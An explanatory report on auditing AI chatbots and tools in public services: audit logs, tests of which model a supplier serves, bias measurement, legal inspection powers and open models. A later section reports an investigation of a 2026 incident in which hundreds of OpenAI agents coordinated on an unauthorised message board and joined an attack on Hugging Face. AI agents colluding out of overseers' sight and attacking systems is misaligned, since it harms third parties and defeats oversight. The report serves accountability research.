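| Official's action | Accepted, edited or overrode, and the edited text | Whether staff correct mistakes more often for some groups |
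| Final outcome | The decision, the amount and the date | Whether the model's mistakes reached claimants |
| Appeal | Whether the person appealed, and the result | Mistakes that the agency missed |

Appeal records leave out people who were misled but never appealed. If a benefits chatbot wrongly tells someone that they can't make a late claim, they may never make one, so there will be no refusal or appeal for an auditor to find. The auditor should therefore also have someone who knows benefits law check the answers in a random sample of conversations.

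Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose logging decisions about the service as well. Their trail records who approved each release, any exemption from the normal checks and the reason for it, in the same sequence as the technical changes. To make tampering visible, each entry contains a hash, which is a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

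hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

If someone edits entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. But anyone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the agency should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the national audit office. The chain also can't show events that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues add that even a complete trail establishes only the order of events, and an investigator still has to work out what caused what.

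The agency, the vendor and the developer may each hold part of the audit trail. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish signed references to its own entries, with version numbers and hashes but no confidential content. An auditor could then check whether the model the agency logged is the one the supplier released.

Australia's government has made auditability compulsory for its agencies, but the details are loose. *Statement 4* of its technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability" and lists what this may include, such as the system version and a record of who changed the system, on what authority and why. The list also includes "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs, so an agency might reasonably think it can switch off the most useful part of the log. Retrieved text, staff overrides and appeals aren't on the list.

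Agencies have good reason to limit the records they keep, because people tell a benefits service about their health, debts and families. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail and storing the full text separately under stricter access. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a transcript is genuine, but needs the transcript itself to judge whether the answer was fair. Redaction can also hinder a discrimination audit, because removing names such as Clarke and Hussain may remove the cause of a difference in the answers. An agency could keep the full text until the appeal deadline has passed, then delete most of it and keep a random sample with coded identities for longer.

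### Checking which model is answering

The model version in the log is usually the one the supplier reported. An auditor can check it by sending the same questions to the deployed service and to a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own service, and comparing the answers.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheap version of this test for companies that resell access to models. They ask five questions that each have a fixed set of answers, such as choosing a number or a colour, and repeat each one 50 times. Models have different favourites. For each question, a chi-squared test gives p, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both services behave identically. They then combine the five results:

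T = ⅕ Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)].

A question with p = 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while one with p = 0.001 adds about 318. Four questions with p = 0.5 therefore can't mask a fifth with p = 0.001, and the combined p-value for all five would be about 0.005.

The team tried all 240 pairings of 16 models, and the average combined p-value was below 0.005 in every pairing. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

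But the test often rejected the right model when only its settings had changed. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes, such as a new persona. Since public services nearly always add a system prompt, the auditor has to give the trusted copy the same prompt or get a connection that bypasses the service's prompt.

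Other tests have the same problem. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to unchanged models, and two earlier text-based tests wrongly reported a substitution in 67% and 53% of cases. The first of those tests had previously flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models, so some of those providers may have been honest. *AgentProv* instead offers the model several software tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. This test caught all 630 attempted substitutions among 36 models and raised no false alarms when each model was compared with itself. With added system prompts, its false-alarm rate was 7%, though this was measured on only five fairly small models. The test also requires the auditor to give the model a choice of tools, which a benefits chatbot may not allow.

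A supplier might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that an earlier test did no better than chance once 20% of the answers came from a substitute. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, had more success by running the claimed model themselves and scoring how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ².

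Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the team corrects for a common shift and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for all 26 ordinary honest services. But the test almost never detected one very plausible substitute, the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's platform and gave long answers, the detection rate was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The test also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor couldn't use it on the Anthropic model behind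 GOV.UK Chat.

Suppliers can also save money by storing the same weights with less precision, and whether a test detects this may depend on the questions it uses. In an experiment with one small model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that 42% of answers to one kind of question revealed the compressed version, compared with 6% for another kind, which was about the same as the false-alarm rate.

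All these tests fail if a supplier recognises the auditor's questions and sends only those to the agreed model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic checks on a small share of requests to verify that the supplier ran the agreed model. The checks slowed the service by less than 1% in the paper's experiments, but an agency would have to persuade its supplier to build them in.

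### Watching for silent updates

If the developer changes the model everywhere at once, the auditor may have no unchanged copy to compare it with, but can still compare the service with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial services every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the next token. They identified 37 suspected changes. Two were in the four services they tracked on Microsoft's Azure cloud, one of them running GPT-4o, and none were in the 19 run by OpenAI itself. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

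Only 23% of the services on a large marketplace return next-word probabilities, so a 2026 method uses text alone. It looks for prompts where two possible next words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which word it produces. Over 23 days, the method detected eight lasting changes among 53 services. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

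Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so an alarm doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but it does give the agency a reason to rerun its secret test questions immediately. Monitoring is useful even where a supplier has promised to announce changes, as some American contracts will require (see "Legal powers to inspect and ways to protect secrets").

### Measuring outcomes when records lack ethnicity or disability

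Even with complete logs, an auditor may be unable to tell whether the service refuses more valid claims from one ethnic group, because many agencies record age and sex but not ethnicity, religion or disability.

The agency could use an identity number, or a name and date of birth, to link its log to another official record that contains the missing characteristic, such as a health record. A separate team could do the matching and give the auditor only totals. Links fail more often for people who move frequently or whose names have several spellings, and these may be the people the service treats worst. Before relying on the results, the auditor should compare outcomes for people whose records were linked with outcomes for those whose records were not.

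A voluntary survey lets people describe themselves, which is especially valuable for disability, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the agency refuses 200 of 1,000 Polish claimants and 100 of 1,000 others, a gap of ten percentage points. If 20% of the refused Polish claimants reply to the survey and 40% of everyone else does, it would contain 40 refusals among 360 Polish respondents and 40 among 400 others. The refusal rates would then be 11% and 10%, a gap of about one point. The agency can reduce this problem by surveying everyone when they apply, before they know the result.

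The auditor can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses with Bayes' rule:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(g | s) × P(a | g),

where g is the group, s the surname and a the area. This assumes that, within a group, surname tells nothing more about where someone lives. Mistakes in the estimates usually hide part of the gap. If 80% of the people labelled as group A really belong to it, and 10% of those labelled as B belong to A as well, the measured gap will be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true one, so ten points would look like seven. The auditor can divide by 0.7 to correct this, but only if the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the outcomes. That could easily be wrong if officials themselves react to names. Estimates like these are good enough to find a possible problem in a large caseload, but not to decide what happened to one claimant, and surnames are no use for disability.

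European law now gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data to check AI systems for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the AI Act originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Amendments in force since summer 2026 extend the permission to bias detection and correction in AI models and systems more generally. The use must be strictly necessary, and organisations must consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first, replace identities with codes, restrict access and onward sharing, and delete the data promptly. The amendments don't require anyone to look for bias, so an agency that wants to avoid finding it can still choose not to collect the data.

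### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY, with access only to the public chat window, found serious errors. The chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers and told employers they could take workers' tips, as VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* recounts. It was still online that April, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

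The New York City Comptroller's auditors had more evidence for their *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). They obtained the technology office's own reports on the chatbot, including users' ratings, and asked the chatbot questions themselves. One of the office's reports showed that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. When the auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question.

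Access to the office's reports also let the auditors check its claim of over 95% accuracy. They recalculated the figure using the number of questions asked instead of prompts recorded, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office's report for that month listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some easily.

The office and the auditors also disagreed about user satisfaction. People asked over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office said that about 2.25% of all responses got negative feedback, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred the share of ratings that were negative, 71%. That is probably too high, since annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. Having experts mark 400 randomly chosen conversations would have been much more informative than either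 figure.

The evidence clearly shows that the chatbot made errors, but only suggests that it discriminated against some users. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but did answer a tidier version, and the auditors inferred that people with learning disabilities or English as a second language might get worse answers. They did not measure this, and would have needed many more pairs of questions or data on who was asking. The landlord advice could have led landlords to discriminate, but it is not evidence that the chatbot treated its users unequally.

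The auditors also could not tell whether the chatbot's wrong answers were lies or errors, because they did not compare its answers with its reasoning or the documents it had retrieved. The office's accuracy figure was misleading, but the auditors did not allege that this was deliberate. When they asked the office to test the chatbot systematically for flaws, the office replied that it already did so and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

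In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the city's chatbot, mentioning that it cost around half a million dollars. The city had not yet set a date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026).

Few audit offices have much experience with generative AI. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) notes that national audit offices developed their current standards without AI in mind. The Dutch Court of Audit is further along. It has a detailed framework that covers governance, models and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics, and has used it on government systems.

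### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office evaluated its two asylum tools itself, with access to the interview transcripts, the summaries, the decisions and the caseworkers. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the summarising tool saved 23 minutes per case. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the users surveyed, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. The summaries lacked references to the transcript, which made them slower to check.

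The department found no effect on the quality of decisions, but this is limited evidence that the tool does no harm. Caseworkers never used the worst 9% of summaries, so the pilot couldn't measure the harm those might do in a service without the specialists. The comparison was also small, with 334 logged cases using the tool and 95 without it. If about half of all claims succeed, the difference in success rates would have to be at least about 16 percentage points for samples of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The department checked decision quality on only a sample of cases, so the evidence on quality is weaker still.

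The tool that searches country information saved 37 minutes per case, and users said that it gave enough information for 82% of their queries. Outcomes were similar across nationalities with and without the tool. For the summarising tool, the department found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but acknowledged that it had too few cases to test all characteristics. The evaluation found errors in the summaries, but it left discrimination largely untested and did not test for deception. Rickman's study of care notes found that one model left out more of women's health conditions than men's. The department could test for similar bias by swapping the sex or nationality in transcripts and comparing what the summaries omit.

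Outsiders have had to work mainly from documents. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the campaign group Foxglove obtained official papers on the errors through freedom of information law. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that Methods Analytics developed the tools with the Home Office. Caseworkers were using both tools, which run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, by June 2026, according to Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026). This use may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality, according to a legal opinion described by the immigration law site EIN. To show that an omission affected a particular decision, an asylum applicant would need the summary, the full transcript and a record of what the caseworker read.

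## Legal powers to inspect and ways to protect secrets

To get those asylum records or a developer's training data, an applicant or auditor needs either a legal power to demand them or the holder's consent. Most powers make it easier to get material from a public body than from the company that developed its model. Britain's National Audit Office has a right to documents that the body it is examining holds or controls. That would include the system prompt and logs of the invented benefits chatbot, but not training data that only the developer has. The data protection regulator can demand information from companies that handle personal data, and the equality regulator can require documents during a formal inquiry or investigation. Parliament wrote these powers before public services used language models, whereas the European Union has written some specifically for AI.

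### What European authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act gives inspection powers to three kinds of body: market surveillance authorities, which are national regulators that check products on the market; fundamental-rights bodies, such as equality regulators; and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Several of the powers concern "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many used in migration and in access to essential services. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026, and the table shows the main powers as they now stand.

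| Article | Who can use it | What they can get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74(12) | Market surveillance authority | Full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, remotely where appropriate | Relevant to the authority's tasks and limited to what they require |
| 74(13) | Market surveillance authority | The system's source code | The authority gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found checks based on data and documents insufficient or exhausted them |
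| 75(3) | Market surveillance authority | Information about the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system | The authority has made every appropriate effort to get it and can't finish its investigation without it |
| 77 | Fundamental-rights body | Documents that the Act requires; technical testing of a high-risk system if these don't settle the matter | Necessary for the body's mandate; requests go to the market surveillance authority |
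| 92 | AI Office | Access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Other information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |

The European Commission's *Article 74* lets an authority examine the data before it may ask for the code, which happens to suit language models because the data is usually more informative than the code. But the article doesn't mention weights. An authority might argue that they count as source code or documentation, and a developer would probably contest that.

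Supply chains are a bigger obstacle. Article 74 puts the duty to give access on the provider, the company that places the system on the market. If a vendor builds a tool for assessing benefit claims on a model rented from another developer, it can hand over its own fine-tuning examples but not that developer's training data. The authority then has to ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3), reproduced by SpringLex (2024). The Office must reply within 30 days, but it supplies only the information it considers relevant. A national authority trying to find out why the tool refuses claimants named Hussain more often than those named Clarke would therefore depend on the Office's judgment about which training records are relevant.

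Article 77 may be the most useful of these powers for investigating discrimination. If the documents don't show whether a breach has occurred, an equality regulator can ask the market surveillance authority to organise testing, and the authority must involve the regulator closely. A name-swapping test could give the regulator strong evidence without a dispute over access to the training data. The 2026 amendments left the testing provision unchanged but changed how rights bodies get documents. These bodies now request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. Rights bodies keep any power that other laws give them to question a company directly. Article 77 covers only public bodies, so it gives no powers to claimants or campaign groups.

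Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Under the conditions reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an evaluation must concern either the developer's duties, such as publishing a summary of training content, or systemic risk. Unequal answers from one agency's chatbot do not fit either condition well, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The Commission has also drawn up implementing rules for these evaluations, which are available on EUR-Lex. A draft of the procedural rules covered source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

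The 2026 amendments also strengthened the AI Office's powers in cases where the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the finished system, such as when an agency subscribes directly to a developer's own chatbot. The Office can question the developer's staff, copy its records, appoint outside auditors, and order the developer to provide access and explanations. It can also order the company to keep data, which could stop a developer from deleting saved versions of a model during an investigation. Companies that refuse risk daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

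The Office can enter only premises in the EU, while many large developers have their main offices in the United States. Its exclusive authority doesn't cover a public body that only uses the system; national authorities still supervise that body. A British regulator can't use any of the Office's powers, even to examine the same model.

### What the delay to December 2027 leaves in force

The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had wanted the duties to apply once it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains.

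The regulation didn't postpone the inspection powers, but it left authorities with less to inspect. Article 77 gives access to documents that the Act requires, and the Act doesn't yet require most of the documents for a benefits or asylum system. The regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 74's rights to data and code don't apply to any system before December 2027.

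Several other duties are already in force, according to Cooley, another law firm. The bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model developers since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI, and the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Equality and data protection law still apply, so a claimant doesn't have to wait until 2027 to challenge a discriminatory answer.

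The wait could be much longer for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation's text applies the 2030 deadline only to systems that were already on the market, although Cooley presents it as the deadline for public-sector systems generally. An agency that deploys a new kind of system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply, while one that first deploys it in 2028 gets no extra time. This gives agencies an incentive to deploy early. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but a new system prompt might not.

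### How Civio won access to BOSCO's code

Spain's best-known dispute over a public algorithm concerns a much simpler program, BOSCO, which decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish journalism and transparency organisation, compared BOSCO's outcomes with those of its own eligibility calculator. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts that in 2019 the organisation reported significant errors that denied the discount to people entitled to it.

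Civio asked the responsible ministry for the source code in 2018, and the ministry didn't answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical documentation and test results but withheld the code as intellectual property. A court upheld that decision in December 2021 and added public security as a reason. The National High Court agreed in April 2024. The Supreme Court heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for Civio on 9 September.

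The government had relied on two technical assessments, which Civio described. One warned that someone might mine cryptocurrency at the ministry's headquarters or reach applicants' personal data. In the other, an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre argued that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. The Supreme Court objected that the second argument would block every request for source code. It reasoned that engineers can generally foresee security risks and design for them, and that outside scrutiny may find flaws the authorities missed. It also accepted that publishing a program's rules doesn't require publishing the data of the people it assesses.

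On intellectual property, the court found that the government had never explained what harm disclosure would do. It gave the argument less weight because the state owned BOSCO and wasn't selling it. It also considered that BOSCO decides automatically without giving reasons, and that one mistake in its code can deny the discount to thousands of people.

Civio has since published an English translation of the judgment. Its public case file also contains the ministry's functional analysis of BOSCO and a set of use cases, but the list of documents ends with the ruling and doesn't include the code.

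Reading BOSCO's source code shows how it decides, because people wrote its conditions into the code. If a line refused everyone whose income record was missing, a reader could see who would lose out. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights instead, so the same code could run one model that explains backdating to both Clarke and Hussain and another that explains it only to Clarke.

A request for code could still reveal a lot about the software around the model. In the benefits chatbot, this would include the five-minute time-out, the filters and the steps that assemble the prompt. The Spanish precedent seems strongest for such code when the agency owns it. It is weaker for a rented model, because a company owns the model. A government might also argue that a tool for summarising files only assists officials and does not make decisions.

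### American contracts and state laws

American agencies can get some access by contract. The General Services Administration handles much of the federal government's buying. Its clause GSAR 552.239-7001, effective since 19 October 2026, gives the government a right to run automated assessments of the AI it buys, whereas Memorandum M-26-04 has agencies ask vendors for documents. The clause also requires seven-day notice of material changes.

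With the right to run tests, an agency could send thousands of paired questions that differ only in a name, without worrying that the supplier might object to the volume or purpose. That would be enough for most discrimination tests. The right is less useful for detecting deception, because it doesn't cover activations, training records or a developer's internal results. It also belongs to the government, so an outside auditor would need an agency to run the tests or delegate them.

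With a notice period, an agency knows when to rerun its tests, so it should have the questions ready beforehand. The value of the notice depends heavily on which changes count as material. A supplier might honestly regard a small filter adjustment as routine even if it removes the backdating rule from some answers, so agencies would still need to watch for unannounced changes.

State and city laws are narrower. Besides New York City's law on hiring tools, Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 California law on companion chatbots and children as a recent law requiring audits or related assessments. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting, and a chatbot that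 misled thousands of claimants about their benefits almost certainly wouldn't either.

### Why companies resist, and what they could offer

Developers give three main reasons for refusing access: training methods and data are trade secrets, corpora and logs contain personal information, and stolen weights could let someone run the model without its safeguards. These concerns have some basis. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used even ordinary query access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training text and train rival models on its answers.

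The Spanish court's answer on security is hard to apply to model weights, because a government can repair a flaw that a reader finds in BOSCO's code, but a developer can't recall a leaked model. Refusing all inspection is still hard to justify. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

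Legal protections for personal data can obstruct an audit. Article 4a of the AI Act newly permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, but only if no other party receives or accesses the data. A company relying on that permission therefore couldn't send the records to an outside auditor. The auditor might have to write the analysis and let the company run it, and would then need a way to confirm that the company ran it honestly.

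Four methods offer different compromises.

| Method | How it protects the developer | What the auditor still has to trust | Maturity and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Material stays on the developer's premises, under a confidentiality agreement | That the developer produced the right records | In use; expensive in expert time |
| Controlled interface | The auditor can run only permitted operations and never receives the weights | That the interface connects to the real model | Routine for queries, less so for activations and fine-tuning; cheap once built |
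| Secure computing environment | Protected hardware runs an agreed program and releases only the result | The hardware maker, and that the inputs are genuine | Commercially available; needs specialist setup |
| Cryptographic proof | The developer proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data | That the statement answers the right question | Practical for small checks, far from routine for large-scale training |

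A secure computing environment can protect the auditor as well. The developer loads its model weights and the agency loads its secret test questions about benefits, both encrypted. The processor decrypts them only inside protected memory and signs a record of which program it ran. The agency gets a score, and the developer never sees the questions. However, researchers have broken such protections on machines they could physically handle, so a neutral data centre would be safer than a machine the developer owns.

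Cryptographic methods usually start with a commitment. The developer computes a hash of every document in its corpus, then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one hash remains. It gives that last hash to the auditor. If the auditor later picks a document number at random, the developer has to show the document and the hashes that link it to the final one. For a billion documents, that takes only about

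log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 30

hashes. Changing the document would break the link, so the developer can't replace an embarrassing page after learning which one the auditor chose. An auditor could use this to draw 400 random documents for a filter check and read them on the developer's premises.

The commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that corpus, but a zero-knowledge proof could in principle. Such a proof shows, without revealing the data, that a computation on committed data gave a stated result. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that proposes audits of this kind, but its experiments used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Proving every step of a large language model's training would probably take far more computation than the training itself.

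Proofs about individual answers are closer to practical use because a supplier can prove a small random sample of them, as *IMMACULATE* proposes. But proving a test score does not make up for questions missing from the test.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The investigation shows how on-site access works when the company can set the terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

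The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation had worked.

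OpenAI first offered METR a two-day visit and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra time clearly improved the report. On the third visit, for example, the team learned that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name, not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought. To check that the final set was reasonably complete, they took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it.

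Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. METR warns that the AI agents it used were often unreliable and hard to check. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the breach. An auditor would ideally use an unrelated model, but the developer would then have to let the transcripts leave its systems or allow the other model into them.

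OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says so. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged making some drafting and redaction decisions partly because it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

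The access was generous for a voluntary arrangement but fell short of what METR had called for in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A really thorough inquiry would also retrain models without parts of that data, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI provided transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, which established much of what the agents did. Without the training records, outsiders could not determine why the agents did it. With the same access, an auditor of the benefits chatbot might document all its false denials of backdating and still be unable to say whether a reward model had caused them.

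### Four levels of assurance

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would let readers see such differences. At AI Assurance Level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to be the minimum for frontier AI. At Level 2, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and examines risks across the whole organisation. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

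At Levels 3 and 4, auditors examine all relevant systems and processes and assume less at each level. At Level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, such as keeping a second set of training records. Cryptographic and hardware methods would have to improve considerably before either level became feasible.

The OpenAI investigation seems closer to Level 1 than Level 2. It had unusually rich raw evidence, but it covered one incident, and the company controlled the scope and much of the access. The scale is also of limited use for public services, because it ranks confidence in claims about safety and security at frontier companies. A Level 2 audit could be excellent on cyberattacks and never compare the answers that Clarke and Hussain get. An agency should therefore specify both the audit level and the question auditors must answer.

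Brundage and colleagues want governments to put audit requirements into procurement. For a British agency with no statutory power over an American developer, this is probably the most realistic way to get beyond Level 1. A single agency may have little bargaining power, but a supplier would find it harder to refuse a requirement in a contract that many departments share.

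## What open weights, open code and open data change

A public body that can't obtain a developer's records by law or contract can choose a model whose developer has already published some of them. But what developers call "open" varies widely. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights and little about their data, while a few research groups publish nearly everything. Each published part lets an auditor do some of the work without asking the developer.

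| Public part | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Keep a fixed copy, repeat any test, read activations, fine-tune |
| Inference code | Run the weights as the developer intended, and check how settings change the answers |
| Training code | See the order of the stages and what the training rewarded or penalised |
| Training corpus | Count, search and trace text |
| Filter code and thresholds | Rerun the filters on fresh web pages and compare removal rates between groups |
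| Post-training sets | Read the example answers and preference pairs |
| Intermediate versions | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared |
| Evaluation code | Rerun a published score and see which groups the test left out |

An auditor learns more from open weights, code and data together than separately. Intermediate versions of the model might show that the benefits chatbot began to treat Clarke and Hussain differently during fine-tuning, but the auditor also needs the fine-tuning set to find the examples responsible. None of these open components includes the agency's own system prompt, document collection or logs.

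### What counts as open

The US procurement clause that took effect in October 2026 sets an unusually strict standard for a "fully open model". The law firm Wiley summarises the clause's definitions in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The table compares them with the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative adopted in 2024, and with the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act.

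| Definition | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clause: fully open model | Public | Public, for training, validation, inference and data processing | Training, validation and test sets public |
| US clause: open-weight model | Public | Training code not public | Not public |
| US clause: open-LLM component | No separate rule | Source code that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute | No separate rule |
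| Open Source AI Definition | Openly licensed | Complete code for training and running the system | A description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| EU exemption | Public under a free and open-source licence, with information on architecture and use | Training code not required | Only the public summary that all general-purpose models need |

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires only a description of the training data because developers can't lawfully share some of it, such as medical records. That is a reasonable compromise for someone building a similar model, but an auditor can't search a description for a sentence about backdating. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included even the data information that the definition requires.

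Some models fall between the American categories. Nvidia releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in a Harvard lecture (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*). A model could also qualify as fully open even if its developer did not release its intermediate versions or the text its filters rejected.

These labels have legal consequences. American contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components, but they do for open-weight models, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. That gives developers a modest reason to publish their data. The European exemption may instead reduce disclosure, because it excuses developers from giving technical documentation to the AI Office and to companies that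 build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. A public body could therefore test such a model without restriction and still receive less information about its training than a proprietary supplier would have to provide.

### What an auditor can do with weights alone

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, used public weights to check the Chinese company Z.ai's claims about its model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the team downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not need to query Z.ai's service. The team used the compressed version that Z.ai itself seems to serve, and first reproduced two of the company's published scores to check its setup.

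Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test. The tests differed, so this doesn't prove that Z.ai's figures were wrong, but the company had no chance to tune the model to CAISI's questions. CAISI also found that leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered the mathematics scores by 5–10%, so auditors need the developer's prompts as well as the weights.

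A downloaded copy of the weights stays the same, so an auditor could repeat a test two years later for a claimant's appeal. The auditor could also read activations with a probe, or fine-tune the model to look for hidden behaviour.

### Audits of political censorship

Outsiders have used these freedoms most thoroughly to study how Chinese models handle politics, which matters to some public services. For example, if a tool like the Home Office's country information search ran on a model that left out facts about Xinjiang, a Uyghur asylum applicant could be harmed. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek and warned that it conceals key information when asked about Estonia's security, according to the think tank CEPA.

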